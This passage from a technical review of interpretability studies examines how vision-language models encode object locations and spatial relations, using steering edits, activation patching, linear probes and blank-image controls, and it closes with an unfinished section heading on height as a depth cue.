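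| Model | Object-word IDs on object words | Object-word IDs on "left" and "right" | Direction-word IDs on object words | Direction-word IDs on "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3B | 81.2% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen, 7B | 72.4% | 48.0% | 38.8% | 6.1% |
| LLaVA, 7B | 46.3% | 26.2% | 30.5% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA, 13B | 48.3% | 15.3% | 19.4% | 8.2% |

Adding the IDs to object words has the strongest effect in all four models. But in the Qwen models, adding them to "left" and "right" also reversed nearly half of the answers. Some of those reversals may come from disruption, since the comparison doesn't include adding noise to those words. The LLaVA models stay just under 50% even in the best case.

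### How large the added vectors are

The high noise rate makes sense given the size of the edits. Kang and colleagues scaled each ID to five times the length of the activation it was added to. They argue that subtracting the opposing ID keeps the total length in check. But subtracting a vector that points the opposite way makes the sum longer. If the two IDs have an angle of φ between them, the length of the added vector is

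5|h| √(2 − 2 cos φ)

This length is 10|h|, ten times that of the original activation, when the IDs are opposite, and about 7|h| when they are at right angles. It would fall to |h| only if cos φ were 0.98, meaning the two IDs were almost identical.

In the invented example, the activation of "cup" on the left is (4, 1), which has a length of about 4.1. Moving the cup to the right changes the activation to (6, 3), a difference of about 2.8. An edit by this recipe would add a vector about 41 long, turning (4, 1) into roughly (41, 19) and leaving little of the word's original content.

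Kang and colleagues gave the noise vectors in the control the same norm as the spatial IDs. If they matched the norm of a single ID rather than the difference between two, the spatial edit was up to twice as long as the noise, and the comparison favours the edit.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested smaller edits. They asked ten VLMs which quadrant of a photograph contained an object, with four lettered options. For each quadrant they averaged the activations of the object words, then edited a word by adding

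α (average for the new quadrant − average for the true quadrant)

With α = 1, the edit is as large as the average difference between objects in the two quadrants. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the edit produced the new quadrant's letter than a random vector of the same length did.

| Model | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.1 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 14.4 |
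| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.7 | 2.5 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 29.4 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 5.3 | 14.4 | 33.3 | 30.8 |

The edit does very little at its natural size: the largest effect among the ten models is 5.3 points, in Janus-Pro. The image tokens and other words may still carry the true location and outweigh a small change to one word. The averages may also miss some of what would change if the object really moved. The mirror swap avoids this second problem because it inserts activations the model produced, so it is better evidence that object words matter in ordinary use.

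The effect at α = 5 is at least specific to the axis and the word edited. Vectors for the perpendicular axis changed the result by at most about 3 points, and applying the correct vector to a word that didn't name the object changed it by less than 2. When Wang and Xu tested the axes separately on pairs of objects from COCO, horizontal edits had an effect of 21 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 17 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Vertical edits had an effect of only 6 points in Qwen and none in LLaVA.

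In one of Wang and Xu's controls, the steering effect nearly disappeared when the image was blank grey. This happened in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. They take this as evidence that the vectors depend on the image and don't merely reflect patterns in language. But if the later layers read the location from the word alone, steering should still work with a blank image, so the result could also mean that the model needs something from the image tokens to use the location on the word. The control used only 20 examples per quadrant, and a blank image is unusual input.

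### Tracing errors to a stage

A wrong answer can come from the vision encoder, the transfer from image to words, or the later reasoning about the words. Kang and colleagues used spatial IDs to tell these sources of error apart in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaMA-3.2-Vision-11B, the two models with the most errors on COCO-spatial.

Researchers projected the activations of both object words onto the spatial directions and compared the resulting left–right difference with the true difference. In both models, the location vectors deviated towards the wrong left–right order more often when the model's answer was wrong. The later layers therefore seem to use the locations they receive, and many errors must start before those layers.

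To look for errors in the encoder, they blurred either the object in question or one of four other places in the photograph. Each image got the score

(lowest probability of the correct word with another place blurred) − (probability of the correct word with the object blurred)

A negative score means that some other place mattered more than the object. LLaVA's scores were lower for wrong answers than for right ones, which suggests that its encoder had failed to find the object. LLaMA's scores showed no such difference, so Kang and colleagues attribute its errors to the transfer from image to words. However, LLaVA's scores could also be lower for wrong answers because the correct word already has a low probability in those cases, so blurring the object can't reduce it much further. This wouldn't explain why LLaMA shows no difference.

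Correcting the IDs is a more direct test. On synthetic pictures, adding the correct IDs to the object words at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy by 13.4%. LLaMA gained at most about 1%, from corrections in layers just before the merging point, but it had fewer errors to correct. LLaVA's gain shows that its language model can use better locations. Oddly, the same correction did little in LLaVA's middle layers, where object words normally have their influence. Kang and colleagues describe the diagnosis as preliminary.

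### Training with spatial IDs

Models that answered more COCO-spatial questions correctly were also easier to steer. Kang and colleagues defined steerability as the effect of spatial IDs minus the effect of noise, so better models may score higher partly because they are less sensitive to noise. The team also tried strengthening the IDs during training.

They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B on synthetic pictures like those used to extract the IDs, and changed only parts of the last six layers of the vision encoder. Each batch held 15 images of the same object in different places. They subtracted the batch average from the object word's activation at layer 11 to get the model's current spatial ID for each image. An extra loss term was lower when the cosine similarity between this ID and the correct one was higher. A control run used only the usual loss for predicting the answer. The table shows accuracy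 on the real photographs of COCO-spatial.

| Training steps | Usual loss only | With spatial-ID loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% |
| 800 | 83% | 83% |
| 1,600 | 84% | 84% |
| 2,400 | 85% | 88% |
| 3,200 | 85% | 91% |

After 3,200 steps, the model trained with the extra loss reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the control. This gain came from changing the vision encoder, whereas SpatialLadder's came from retraining the language model, so spatial training of either component can evidently help.

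The extra loss may raise the best accuracy a model can reach, or it may only get the model there sooner. Kang and colleagues write in the main text that both versions peaked at around 90% before overfitting, but in the supplement they describe the gain as about 6 points above the level where the control had stopped improving. They report one model and one pair of training runs, so chance differences between the runs could also affect the size of the gain.

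## From two locations to a relation between two objects

Suppose that the activations of "cup" and "plate" hold the correct locations, with the cup in column 5 of the image and the plate in column 20. To answer "Is the cup left of the plate?", the model still has to compare the two columns in the right order. The cup is the target, the object that the question locates, and the plate is the reference object. The relation depends on the sign of

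x(target) − x(reference)

where x is the column.

| Question | Target | Difference | Relation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cup left of the plate? | cup | 5 − 20 = −15 | left | yes |
| Is the plate left of the cup? | plate | 20 − 5 = +15 | right | no |

Both questions concern the same photograph and the same two locations. Only the roles differ, and keeping track of them is called role binding.

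A model can sometimes get the right answer without subtracting one object's location from the other's. If the two objects are on opposite sides of the picture, the target's location is enough. Adding a third object removes this shortcut. In a row of cup, plate and bowl, the plate is right of the cup but left of the bowl, so the model has to take the reference object into account.

### Two routes from the image to the answer

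*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) compares two routes by which visual information could reach the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer. In the direct pathway, the information goes straight from the image tokens to the last token. In the text-mediated pathway, it goes from the image tokens to the words of the question, and from there to the last token.

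Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, and they gave it three tasks:

- Recognition: "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- Localization: "Where is the star in the image?"
- Relations: "Where is the star in relation to the circle?"

They paired images that called for different answers to the same question, and kept only pairs that the model answered correctly. Then they ran the model on one image and replaced the activations of all the question's words, in every layer, with those from its run on the other image. The image tokens and the question's words now supported different answers.

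| Task | Images | Answer follows question words | Answer follows image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | natural | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relations | synthetic | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relations | natural | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localization | synthetic | 0% | 100% |
| Localization | natural | 89.9% | 10.1% |

For relations, patching one layer at a time showed that the influence moved from the image tokens to the question words in the middle layers, and then to the last token. Patching the question words had no effect on recognition in any layer. The 32B version of the model followed the question words on at least 99% of the relation questions. The 8B version did so on 98.7% of the relation questions about natural images but only 79.5% of those about synthetic images.

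The synthetic relation task doesn't require subtracting one location from the other, because the reference shape is always in the centre. The target's location alone gives the answer, as it does in the synthetic localization task. Yet the model used a different route for each task, so the second object or the form of the question must affect the route. The wording of the question also has a substantial effect, since listing the possible answers in the prompt changed the route for recognition.

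Salazar and colleagues then blocked attention along one route at a time. When the last token could not attend to the image tokens, accuracy on relations stayed the same on synthetic images and fell by 1.5 points on natural ones. When the question words could not attend to the image tokens, accuracy fell by 10.5 points on synthetic images and 34.9 points on natural ones. The model still answered 89.5% of the synthetic questions correctly, so it can evidently use another route, which may run through the prompt's formatting tokens that the experimenters left unblocked.

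Another test showed that question words can hold information that the model does not normally use. The experimenters replaced the image with random noise and inserted the question words' activations from a run on the real image. The model then recognised the object in 100% of the synthetic cases and 81.9% of the natural ones, although the same words had almost no influence on recognition when a real image was present. Blocking a route therefore shows whether the model can work without it, while patching between two real images is better evidence of which route it normally uses.

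In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?* (2025), Chen and colleagues proposed changing how the last token attends to the image, after observations that this token gives the image little attention. But blocking this attention entirely barely lowered accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B, so its weakness is unlikely to cause most of the model's spatial errors. Increasing it could still help on some questions, since blocking it lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on the What'sUp photographs with "in front of" and "behind". Salazar and colleagues suggest also trying changes to the attention from question words to the image.

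### How the model tells the target from the reference

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, studied where models combine objects' locations with their roles. They reversed the correct answer by swapping either the two objects in the picture or their names in the question. Then they patched activations from the original run into the altered one and checked whether this restored the original answer. They tested LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B, mainly with three objects in a row or column.

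When the two objects had swapped places in the picture, patching the image tokens in the early and middle layers restored the original answer. Patching the words for the two objects worked in the middle layers, and patching the last token worked in the late layers. Patching the strips of image tokens that run through the objects worked better than patching only the tokens on the objects.

When the two object names were swapped in the question, patching the object words or the late activations of the last token restored the answer. Patching the image tokens could not restore it, because those tokens come before the question and were identical in both runs. The object words are therefore the first place where the model can combine the objects' locations with their roles.

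To see whether locations pass from the image to these words, Song, Paperno and Gatt defined a score:

m = (h(target) − h(reference)) · v

h is the activation of an object word minus the average for that kind of object, and v is the direction from "left" to "right" in the activations. A positive m means the target's word encodes a location further right than the reference's word does. Replacing all the image tokens with those from the swapped picture moved m towards the swapped layout. The replacement also changed an average of 62.9% of the answers in LLaVA, 69.1% in InternVL and 51.2% in Pixtral across all layers.

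They also swapped the two objects' location vectors in the object words, without changing the image or the roles. In the best layer, this reversed the preferred answer in 75.0%, 93.8% and 87.5% of cases, respectively. Random vectors of the same length had much weaker effects. But the edit changed both words at once, so it doesn't show how much the reference object's location contributes. The experimenters also defined the score m themselves, and nobody has shown that the model performs this exact subtraction.

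The researchers needed a separate vector for an object's role as target or reference. They took the activation of an object's word when the object was the target and subtracted the activation of the same word when it was the reference. In an ordinary question the target comes first, so this difference would mix up role with word order. They therefore also used questions that put the reference first, such as "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?", and averaged over both forms. The resulting direction was stable and also fitted new examples.

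Subtracting this role vector from the target's word and adding it to the reference's word should make each resemble the other. This edit reduced the correct answer's lead over the reversed one more than random vectors did, mostly in the early and middle layers. The vector therefore influences the answer, but it may not carry the whole role, because the lead can shrink without the answer reversing.

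The researchers then strengthened the roles by adding the vector to the target's word and subtracting it from the reference's word. They chose the layer and strength on synthetic pictures and used the same values for photographs. The table shows how often a model answered both a question and its role-reversed version correctly.

| Model | What'sUp, left/right/on/under set | COCO-spatial |
|---|---|---|
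| LLaVA-1.6 | 70.6% → 73.9% | 87.7% → 91.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 96.1% → 96.6% | 93.9% → 94.8% |
| Pixtral | 69.1% → 72.3% | 81.4% → 83.6% |

The gains are small, but they didn't require searching for the best strength on each failed question. Most of the failures remain, so a weak role signal along this direction can't be their only cause.

### Approximate locations and the heads that use them

The comparison doesn't seem to need exact outlines. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could still judge relations without the target's own image tokens, and they got the same result for the reference object. Replacing the reference object's tokens with an average token lowered the model's accuracy at drawing a box around it from 86.6% to 25.6%, but relation accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.8%. When they also replaced a border one token wide, relation accuracy fell to 92.8%.

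Blocking attention reduced accuracy more. When no token after the image could attend to the object's tokens in any layer, accuracy fell considerably on both tasks. A block of identical average tokens still leaves a clue to the object's place, and blocking attention removes that clue too. The model may therefore need some sign of an object's approximate location, even though it doesn't need the object's exact edges.

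Liu and colleagues also compared the layers at which location and relation become available in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Linear probes identified an image token's place in the grid most accurately around layer 10. To follow the answer, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the last token's activation in each layer. Its accuracy on the relation stayed near chance in the early layers and rose sharply after layer 19.

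To find the attention heads involved, they used an image-editing model to remove the target from each photograph and fill in the background. They then restored one head's activations from the original photograph and measured how much of the lost probability returned. For relations, the most effective heads were around layers 16 to 20, just before the answer appeared in the logit lens. But removing the target also removes information about its identity, so some of these heads may restore information about the object's presence rather than its relation to the reference.

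Only two of the ten most effective heads for relations were also among the top ten for drawing boxes. The top 50 lists shared three heads, about as many as two random lists of 50 would share, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 784 heads in its language model. But switching off the heads that mattered for boxes greatly lowered accuracy on relations, so the two tasks must share some processing.

Other studies also trace object location to a few heads. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that a small set of heads produces attention maps precise enough to draw a box or mask around a named object without further training. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), masking 20 such heads removed most of the attention to the object, and the model drew its box in the wrong place. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that largely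 different heads handle naming an object and locating it. These heads could supply the locations for a comparison, but the tests only involved finding single objects, so they don't show which heads compare two.

### Marking the object that a question refers to

All the experiments above put the image before the question, so the image tokens can't reflect which objects the question names. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) instead asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions such as "What shape is left of the green circle?" before showing it the image. They call the shape that fits the description the referent.

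Linear probes on the image tokens could distinguish the referent from the remaining shape. Their accuracy was near chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. Accuracy stayed at chance in every layer when the model was given no question or a text that only listed the objects.

The researchers then derived a referent vector by taking an object's activations when it was the referent and subtracting its activations when it was not. If a red circle is to the left of the green circle and a blue triangle is to the right, subtracting the vector from the red circle's image tokens and adding it to the blue triangle's makes the model name the blue triangle. This worked in nearly all of the synthetic pictures. The vector also worked on photographs, and random vectors did worse. The edit changed a block of 15 layers rather than a single layer. The team chose the block and the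 strength of the edit that worked best on separate validation examples.

The referent vector has a different function from the role vector. The green circle is the reference object, and the model has to find what lies to its left before it can mark the referent, so the mark partly results from the spatial comparison. Vectors from questions about counting, or about whether a shape was present, also changed the answers to spatial questions, which suggests that these vectors encode something general like "this is the object in question".

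In later layers, the referent's colour and shape became more prominent in its image tokens. Freezing those tokens, so that later layers could not change them, made the model less confident in the correct answer. When the question comes before the image, changes to the image tokens can therefore help the model answer it.

### Errors that give both objects the same relation

If a model ignores the objects' roles, it should give the same relation when the question swaps the objects. For example, it might output "left of" both for the cup relative to the plate and for the plate relative to the cup. Cui, Yang and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors in their study of position codes had this form. They suggest that repairs could target the binding of the relation to the objects, the localization of the objects, or the use of the reference object.

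Any of these faults could produce the same pair of answers. A model with a binding problem might represent both locations correctly but always subtract them in the same order. A model that can't find one of the objects might answer "left" by default. A model that ignores the reference object might answer from the target's position in the image. With the cup in column 3 and the plate in column 8 of a 32-column grid, it would call both "left".

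When there are only two options, even occasional random mistakes can make a model give both objects the same relation. This happens whenever it gets one question of a pair right and the other wrong. Song, Paperno and Gatt report that on What'sUp, Pixtral answered 84.5% of the single questions correctly, and both questions in 72.9% of the pairs. So only one answer was right in about 23% of the pairs, and neither was right in about 4%. About three quarters of Pixtral's errors therefore gave both objects the same relation. If the errors had been independent, the share would have been higher, at 84.5%. A high share of such errors is therefore weak evidence of a specific problem with roles.

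### Where the decisive signal sits

The studies seem to disagree about whether image tokens, object words or the whole question carry the decisive information. They used different questions and replaced different amounts of the network's activity.

| Study | Question | Activations changed | Where the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui, Prakash and colleagues | Colour of the square next to another | Image tokens, from the language model's input onwards | Objects and the background around them |
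| Kang and colleagues | Left or right of another object | Object words, one layer at a time | A narrow band of middle layers |
| Salazar and colleagues | Relation between two objects | All question words, in all layers | Question words |
| Song, Paperno and Gatt | Relation between two objects | Each group of tokens, one layer at a time | Image tokens, then object words, then the last token |

The results for questions about relations fit a single sequence. The image tokens carry the layout at the input of the language model, the object words receive it by the middle layers, and the last token holds the answer near the end. An experimenter can change the answer by patching the tokens at any of these points, as long as the next group of tokens has not yet received the information.

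After working out which square the colour question means, the model still needs that square's colour, which it can get directly from the image tokens. Salazar and colleagues explain the disagreement this way, and treat the colour question as a case of recognition. This would also explain why patching image tokens could change the answer as late as about layer 23 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

The size of the patch matters too. Salazar and colleagues replaced the activations of every question word in every layer, and the answer nearly always changed to match. Wang and Xu made only a small change to the activations of a single object word and found almost no effect, perhaps because other tokens still encoded the original location.

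This sequence shows where the information is at each stage, but not which part of the network compares the two locations. The heads that Liu and colleagues found in layers 16 to 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B are candidates. Researchers could test them by changing the location of only the target or only the reference object and checking whether the heads' output depends on the difference between the two locations.

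### The viewer's left and the object's own left

The formula at the start of this section assumes that "right" means a higher column number, as it does from the camera's viewpoint. More generally, the relation depends on the sign of

e · (p(target) − p(reference))

where p is an object's position in the scene and e points to the right in the chosen frame of reference. For the viewer, e points to the right of the picture. For a chair that faces the camera, the chair's own right is on the left of the picture, so e points the opposite way. A cup that the viewer sees to the left of this chair is on the chair's own right.

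If the chair faces away from the camera, the two frames agree. If it faces the left edge of the picture, its own left is towards the camera, and the column numbers are no longer enough to determine the relation. The model would then also need information about which way the chair faces and how far away each object is.

Cui, Yang and colleagues cite two studies in which VLMs defaulted to the camera's viewpoint when the frame of reference was ambiguous. Users often mean that viewpoint, but it gives the wrong answer when the question is explicitly about a chair's own left. The readout that Li, Du and colleagues built from patch positions had the same limitation and contradicted most true statements made from an object's perspective.

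Mirror-image experiments can't show which frame of reference a model uses. Flipping the photograph swaps left and right for both the viewer and the chair, so the correct answer reverses in both frames. A better test would turn the chair around in place and leave the cup where it is. The answer should then change only if the model uses the chair's frame.

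## Relations that can be decoded but do not decide the answer

A probe may decode the correct relation between a cup and a plate from a model's activations even when the model answers a question about that relation incorrectly. A model can also answer correctly without using the image. For example, it can say that a lamp is above a table because lamps usually are.

### Decoding and influence are separate properties

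In an invented example of how the two properties combine, four models answer whether a cup is on the left or the right. For each model, an experimenter fits a linear probe to h, the activation of the word "cup", and then replaces h with the activation from the mirror image. The model answers "left" when the lead of "left" over "right" is positive.

| h, cup on the left | h, cup on the right | Lead of "left" over "right" | Probe accuracy | Effect of the swap |
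|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | h | 100% | answer changes |
| 1 | −1 | depends only on other tokens | 100% | none |
| (1, 1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) | h₁ × h₂ | 50% | answer changes |
| 1 or −1 at random | 1 or −1 at random | depends only on other tokens | 50% | none |

In the model that multiplies h₁ and h₂, each component is 1 as often for left as for right, so the fitted probe gives both a weight of zero and performs at chance. Yet replacing (1, 1) with (1, −1) changes the lead from 1 to −1.

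Neither probing nor intervention shows where the information came from. If the activation of "lamp" encodes "above" because lamps are usually above tables, a probe can decode the relation and editing the activation can change the answer, even though the image contributed nothing.

### The blank-image test

In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the image's contribution by replacing each photograph with a plain grey image of the same size and leaving the question unchanged. If accuracy falls to chance, the model was using the photograph. If accuracy stays the same, the model's score did not depend on the photograph. If the model scores below chance with the photograph and near chance with the grey image, something in the photograph leads it to the wrong answer.

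They used 1,047 ViewSpatial questions about where one object is relative to another from the camera's viewpoint, each with two opposite options. They also trained linear probes on the last token of the prompt. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Relation | Best probe | Accuracy with photograph | Accuracy with grey image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
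| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

Liao and colleagues amplified the vertical direction in layers 20 to 24, and accuracy rose by about 21 points to 79%, while left–right answers hardly changed. But the same edit raised accuracy by 19 points with the grey image, so the photograph accounted for almost none of the gain. Without the grey-image results, "above" and "below" would seem to be encoded in the model but not used in its answers. The 79% may also be slightly too high because, according to the paper's appendix, they tried different amplification strengths on the evaluation questions.

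Because a grey image is unusual input, another comparison replaced the correct photograph with one from a different question. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers, fell from 82.6% to 50.7% for left–right questions but only from 69.8% to 68.6% for above–below questions. Shuffling the patches of the correct photograph lowered above–below accuracy more, to 60.5%.

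Liao and colleagues attribute the model's answers to vertical questions to a habit of choosing "above". The model got about 99% of the "above" questions right and only about 40% of the "below" questions. But always choosing "above" would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the model scored 70.3% with the grey image. The other 20.3 points must come from the wording, presumably from the names of the objects.

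When the names already suggest the answer, the image adds little, so these questions are a poor test of whether a model can see vertical relations. On What'sUp photographs with "on" and "under", the same model scored 99.5% with the correct photograph and 47.6% with a wrong one. It can therefore use the image to judge a vertical relation when the wording doesn't suggest the answer.

### Depth answers below chance

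Liao and colleagues conclude that Qwen2.5-VL-7B detects depth in these photographs but uses it with the wrong sign. In seven of eight models, steering towards one depth answer made the opposite answer more likely. In Qwen3-VL-8B, rotating the activations by about 180 degrees raised depth accuracy from 21.4% to 77.1% without training.

All of these results would also appear if ViewSpatial's depth labels followed the opposite convention from the models'. Reversing every label would leave the probe's accuracy unchanged, reverse the steering vector, and turn a score of 31% into 69%. Rewording the options as "closer" and "farther" left accuracy at 32.7%, but the new options were still scored against the same labels, so this test doesn't rule out a reversed convention.

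Results on other benchmarks give a reason to check ViewSpatial's labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 99.5% on "in front of" and "behind" in What'sUp, and 72.8% on which object is closer to the camera in 3DSRBench, which uses real scenes. Liao and colleagues suggest that the models learned a convention that conflicts with ViewSpatial's. The model could also be following a depth cue that is misleading in ViewSpatial's scenes.

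The pattern varied across the 14 VLMs tested, which had between 2 and 27 billion weights. The table shows balanced accuracy with the photograph for some of them.

| Model | Left or right | Above or below | In front or behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 47.4% | 57.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.7% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| InternVL3-14B | 88% | 90% | 28.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.8% | 74.5% | 42.2% |
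| Gemma-3-27B | 69.8% | 78.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.7% | 94.6% | 22.4% |

Eleven of the 14 models scored well above chance on left and right. On depth, eight scored 43% or less and the other six between 45.6% and 52.6%, so the claim that models reverse depth doesn't hold for all 14. Liao and colleagues report that the capable models did about as well on vertical questions without the photograph as with it. If those models include Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 94.6%, the wording of the questions must nearly determine the answers.

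### Where location vectors begin to affect the answer

Wang and Xu tested spatial IDs with direction patching, which adds a multiple of the difference between the average activations for two locations. They varied the layer and the size of the edit, and applied the same vectors to the last token of the prompt. The table shows results on GQA photographs for edits five times the average difference. Each number is how much more often, in percentage points, the edit produced the new quadrant's letter than a random vector did.

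| Layer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, object word | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, last token | InternVL3-8B, object word | InternVL3-8B, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 8.2 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 13.7 | 5.5 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 9.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 17.7 |
| 16 | 11.2 | 26.7 | 7.5 | 38.2 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 32.2 | 1.2 | 45.5 |
| 24 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 18.0 |

The influence moves from the object word to the last token, as it did in the patching experiments on relations. In Janus-Pro-7B, however, the edit worked on object words but not on the last token.

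Wang and Xu conclude that object words hold the object's location in early layers, but that this location affects the answer only from the middle layers on. On RefCOCO, their main set of photographs, the edits had almost no effect in the early layers of any model, and the effect peaked somewhere between layers 12 and 32, depending on the model. But on GQA, an effect appeared by layer 4. Wang and Xu didn't measure how well a probe could decode location in each layer. The early edits may do little because the object word hasn't yet received the location, which would fit the results of swapping activations with those from a mirror image.

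When the prompt told the models to think step by step, the effect of editing the object word disappeared almost completely in eight of the ten models. However, Wang and Xu compared the scores of the four answer letters immediately after the prompt, where a model that reasons first would normally write something other than a letter.

They therefore repeated the test in three models just before each model wrote its answer. The edit raised the score of the new quadrant's letter in all three. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, it made that letter the top choice 12.5 points more often than noise did, which means much of the apparent gap came from measuring too early. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, the difference was about 1 point or less, so the signal reached the scores but rarely decided the answer.

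When the prompt asked for only a letter, editing towards wrong quadrants lowered the accuracy of the written answers by 8.9 to 20.6 points in nine models. Janus-Pro's accuracy stayed at 50.0%, although editing had changed its letter scores more than any other model's. Wang and Xu suggest that it writes its answers through a route that these vectors don't affect. The choice of layer may be a simpler explanation. The written-answer test used edits at layer 16, and on GQA the same kind of edit to Janus-Pro had an effect of 31.5 points at layer 12 but only 0.2 points at layer 16.

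### Spatial words that attract the answer

A model can also detect a relation but choose a different one because of the answer options it is given. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, rendered simple scenes, such as a sphere next to a cube, and asked nine open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters where one object was relative to the other. Some models correctly chose "left" over "right", but switched to "behind" when it became a third option. Ma and colleagues call this preference for particular relation words spatial lexical bias.

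The researchers selected 55 extreme cases from seven of the models. In each case, the model answered every two-option question correctly in both orders. Adding one particular spatial word as a third option lowered accuracy by at least 80 points, with an answer counted only if it was right in all six orders. These cases show the bias clearly but don't measure how common it is. They then replaced the added spatial word with an irrelevant one.

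| Added option | Average drop in accuracy | Errors that chose the added word |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial word | 97.8 points | 97.7% |
| "Quartz", "violin" or "lantern" | 16.7 points | 1.3% |

Accuracy was still only 16.3% when the attractive word replaced the original wrong option, so that there were only two options. The number of options therefore isn't the main cause of the low accuracy.

Linear probes on the last token identified the true relation in 99.8% of the cases where the model chose the added word. Probes trained and tested with blank images got only 13.7% right, so the information came from the images. The probes' task was easy because the camera was fixed and the objects were always the same distance apart, in one of four directions. Their success shows that information about the layout reached the last token, but not that the model had already matched it to a word.

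To locate the bias, Ma and colleagues copied the last token's activation from the two-option prompt into the three-option prompt for the same image. This restored the correct answer when they copied it at a layer about 60% of the way through the language model or later. Copying in the opposite direction made correct answers wrong from about the same depth.

They also edited the added word's representation in layer 5 of InternVL2-1B, setting to zero the 100 of its 896 components that differed most between spatial and irrelevant words. Accuracy rose from zero to over 80%, and it rose less when they zeroed 100 random components. The edit may erase the meaning of "behind", so it shows where the word influences the answer but not why the model prefers it. After layer 13, editing the word no longer helped because its influence had moved to the last token.

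Finally, Ma and colleagues retrained only the language model, using pictures of one torus and one pyramid. In the 55 cases, accuracy with three options rose from 2.2% to 91.7%. Across all nine models and six datasets, accuracy with four options rose from 27.8% to 62.1%. They acknowledge that the improvement doesn't prove that the fault began in the language model, since retraining could also compensate for weak visual information.

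When the image comes before the question, its tokens are identical whether the prompt offers two options or three. The change in the answer must therefore arise while the model processes the text, although unclear visual information could make the model easier to mislead.

### Placing the findings

The real results fit the two properties from the invented example less neatly, partly because the studies used different edits.

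| | Edit changes the answer | No effect, or the answer goes against the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Average difference between "above" and "below" (Liao and colleagues); location vectors at five times their natural size (Wang and Xu) | Direction found by the vertical probe (Liao and colleagues); true relation when the model chooses an added word (Ma and colleagues) |
| Not decodable | No clear case in these three studies | Depth in the early layers of Qwen3-VL-8B (Liao and colleagues) |

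In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the direction that best decodes whether one object is above or below another isn't the one that most affects the model's answer. Liao and colleagues' probe decoded the relation with 94.1% accuracy, but removing its direction only lowered the model's accuracy from 58.5% to 57.7%. Removing the direction between the average activations for "above" and "below" lowered it to 50.0%, while removing a random direction resulted in 58.6%.

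Ma and colleagues didn't edit the true relation, so that relation's place in the table is based only on the wrong answers. An earlier result nearly fills the table's empty cell. Cui, Prakash and colleagues' horizontal probe could barely classify vertical positions, yet adding its direction corrected a third of the vertical errors.

### Steering into states the model never reaches

Steering can also exaggerate what a model uses, because a strong push can produce activations that no photograph would.

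Liao and colleagues' left–right results may show a relation that can be decoded but does not decide the answer. Adding the correct direction in layers 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised accuracy from 82.4% to 98.1%, but removing that direction left accuracy almost unchanged at 82.2%. They take this to mean that the model also stores left and right elsewhere. Alternatively, the model may normally make little use of this direction and respond to it only when it is added strongly. There is better evidence that the model normally uses the vertical direction, because removing it in the same way lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 49.2%.

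All three studies used random vectors or random sets of components as controls in at least some experiments, and Cui, Yang and colleagues also used shuffled columns. Wang and Xu, and Liao and colleagues, between them also tried edits to the wrong axis, word or layer. None of these controls rules out the possibility that the model was responding in a specific way to an unnatural activation.

Limiting the size of the edit addresses the problem more directly. Wang and Xu's edits to object words and to the last token both had little effect when their size matched the average difference between real locations. On RefCOCO, the largest last-token effect was 7.2 points at that size and 35.6 points at five times that size, so much of the steering effect appears only with unusually large edits. Liao and colleagues limited their steering vectors to four standard deviations of the activations' normal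 variation along the chosen direction. Almost no photograph would produce a shift that large, but it is much smaller than the vectors Kang and colleagues added.

Swapping activations between real inputs avoids invented values. Ma and colleagues swapped the last token's activations between prompts, so the model had produced each activation itself, though not in combination with the rest of the other prompt. The swap began to work about 60% of the way through the network, where the added word had already affected the choice but the model still had many layers to run. This is more useful to know than that a swap works in the final layers, where it only copies a finished answer.

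## Height in the image as a stand-in for depth

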